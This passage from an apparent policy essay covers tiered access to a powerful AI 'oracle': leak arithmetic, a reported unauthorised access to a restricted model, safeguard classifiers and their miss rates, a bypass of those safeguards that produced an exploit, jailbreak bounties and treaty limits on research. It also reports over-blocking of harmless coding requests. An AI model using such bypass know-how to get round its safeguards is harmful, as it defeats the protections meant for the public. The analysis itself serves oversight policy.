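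Dividing the answer can greatly reduce the risk. If 20 people know one half and 20 others know the other, and neither half is useful alone, the chance that both leak is only about 0.06 per cent at the higher rate, assuming the two groups leak independently. But dividing the answer also prevents anyone from seeing the whole flaw, which was Szilard's complaint about compartments, and the repair team could hardly work that way.

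The formula leaves out theft by outsiders and independent rediscovery. Suppose rival groups together have a 5 per cent chance of finding the same flaw in any given month. Over five years they have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, so a tier of 40 would protect the secret little better than a tier of 4,000 at the lower leak rate. Over six months their chance is only 26 per cent, so the size of the tier can matter much more. Small tiers are therefore most useful while someone is repairing the flaw.

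### What AI companies have tried

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a general approach in which a developer keeps its AI system under its own control and lets people use it at arm's length, ideally through a cloud service. The developer has to limit what users can do and stop them from getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Structured access protects an oracle better than it protects the oracle's answers, because the operator can close a user's account but can't take back an answer the user has already read.

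In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, gave defenders a head start. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox. A US official later said that it had also found weaknesses in classified government systems, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026).

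The restriction seems to have failed on the day the model was announced, when, Bloomberg reported, a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly kept using it, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

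Only about 40 companies had permission to use Mythos Preview, but a security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. An operator who counts organisations instead of people can easily underestimate N by a factor of a hundred. But even with 4,000 people and the higher leak rate, the formula gives only about a one in 370 chance of a leak on the first day. The more likely explanation is that the formula doesn't account for the route the group used, which combined an insider's access with stolen information and a good guess. The group could also put its own questions to the model, so it got more than a single secret.

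On 9 June Anthropic launched two models that come closer to real tiers. Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they find such a request, an older, less capable model answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

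Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This is close to a nuclear compartment, because someone trusted with one subject doesn't automatically get access to another.

An outside bug bounty, which paid people to look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also keeps the traffic on both models for 30 days and logs every time a person looks at it. Thirty days should be long enough to spot a new jailbreak, but it is too short to trace a leak discovered a year later.

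### The June directive

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

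Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is right, the order kept hundreds of millions of people from using a model because of an answer they could have got elsewhere.

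The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the talks more broadly, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

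A weapons laboratory could have obeyed such an order within the hour, because it checks citizenship before it lets anybody in. A public service that admits users without checking can only comply by shutting everyone out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The tiers remained in place after the suspension. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a public Fable 5.1 that September, and a Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

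### A nuclear classifier and resident examiners

Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that people without clearances could read. The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so the two tested the classifier on artificial prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

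Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous test prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4 per cent, which would mean many mistakes in real use. In a trial on real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

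A miss rate of 5.2 per cent is good for screening, but too high for the classifier to be the only safeguard. If each new wording had an independent chance of slipping through, an attacker would need only 13 attempts for an even chance of success, so the operator would have to notice the failed attempts and stop the attacker. The classifier also depends on the NNSA's list, which describes dangers that officials already know about, so it would help much less with an oracle's discoveries.

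Tiered access also needs outsiders who can check that the operator follows its own rules. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

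METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, shows how this kind of access can turn out. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted from the November assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore got METR's conclusion but has to trust METR about the evidence it can't see. A middle tier would be in roughly the same position, relying on conclusions from an oracle's reviewers.

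### Restricting the research instead

Tiered access assumes that somebody has built the oracle. Other proposals would restrict the research that leads to one, partly following the Atomic Energy Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training AI models using more than 10²⁴ calculations and supervise training above 10²².

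They include research because limits on computing power alone wouldn't last. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below the level inspectors would supervise.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. It does not restrict applied work such as medical diagnosis. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning researchers could pursue it under monitoring, or prohibited. Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule as their precedent. Article IX would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries that researchers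 make by accident.

The difficulty is finding out whether anyone is breaking the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, from rewards for whistleblowers to resident auditors like those at American nuclear power plants. Several would also suit an oracle. High-risk organisations would submit controlled research for review before publication and keep records for inspectors. Software would check code and AI conversations and pass only suspicious cases to a person.

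Scher cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two leading AI models took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Secret data centres would therefore be the biggest gap, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts.

Controlling research is harder in most respects than controlling answers. A research ban applies before anyone knows the result, so it has to cover whole lines of inquiry, including many that would have led to nothing dangerous. It also has to reach everyone with the right skills, perhaps tens of thousands of people by Scher's estimate. A rule about an oracle's answers applies to finished text, which reviewers can test, and to an operator that can log every question. But a successful research ban would prevent the oracle from being built,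 leaving no answers to review. Tiered access also doesn't protect against a second oracle whose owner ignores the tiers.

The two approaches overlap when somebody asks an oracle how to build another one. Like a method of enriching uranium, the answer makes a scarce thing easier to produce, so it should probably be restricted to the smallest tier. Fable's classifier against copying the model is a modest version of the same idea.

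### Four objections

The reviewers may not understand an answer. Nobody can follow the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and a superintelligence could produce many results like it. Reviewers can often test what an answer does without knowing why it works, as the five did with the spare controller. Testing is much less useful for a new pathogen, which nobody should make to see whether it spreads, or for a theorem whose uses may take years to emerge. Other AI systems could explain the answer, but then the reviewers would be relying on systems they may not be able to check. Holding back everything they can't assess would be safer, but it would delay many of the discoveries that people built the oracle to make.

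There may also be too many answers for people to review safely. Suppose an oracle handles ten million questions a day and software flags one in a thousand, producing 10,000 files a day. If five people read each file and a reviewer can read 20 a day, the operator needs 2,500 reviewers. At the higher leak rate, the operator should expect about three of them to leak something within five years, and each would have read thousands of dangerous answers.

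Fable's solution is to let software handle nearly everything by giving the user a weaker answer at once. People would read a file only if the user appealed. If one user in a hundred did, 25 reviewers would be enough. The engineer would surely appeal, but a user who doesn't know a better answer exists may not.

A small group of readers would also hold a great deal of power. The five people who read the engineer's answer could have used it to attack a thousand water plants. Compartments limit what each reader learns, and outside examiners can look for abuse. Rotating the readers regularly would stop anyone from becoming indispensable, but more people would know each secret. None of these measures restrains the operator's leaders if they can question the oracle without leaving a record, so an outside body should probably hold a copy of the log.

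Scher and colleagues face a similar objection, because governments could abuse the monitoring in their treaty. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. An oracle's operator could similarly argue that even a flawed system of tiers is better than letting the oracle's owners read all its answers in private. That is a fair argument for having tiers, but it doesn't settle who should have top-tier access.

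The last objection is that other oracles may answer freely. The June directive is a warning, because the government restricted Fable over something that weaker models could do. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how far they take an attacker beyond already available tools. Reviewers could apply the same test to answers. If a public model can find the flaw in the controller, attackers can find it too, and the plants should get the full answer immediately. If no public model can, the operator has some time, but open-weight models were only about three to seven months behind the best closed ones in 2026, depending on the test. The operator would have to repeat the check every few weeks and be ready to bring the review date forward.
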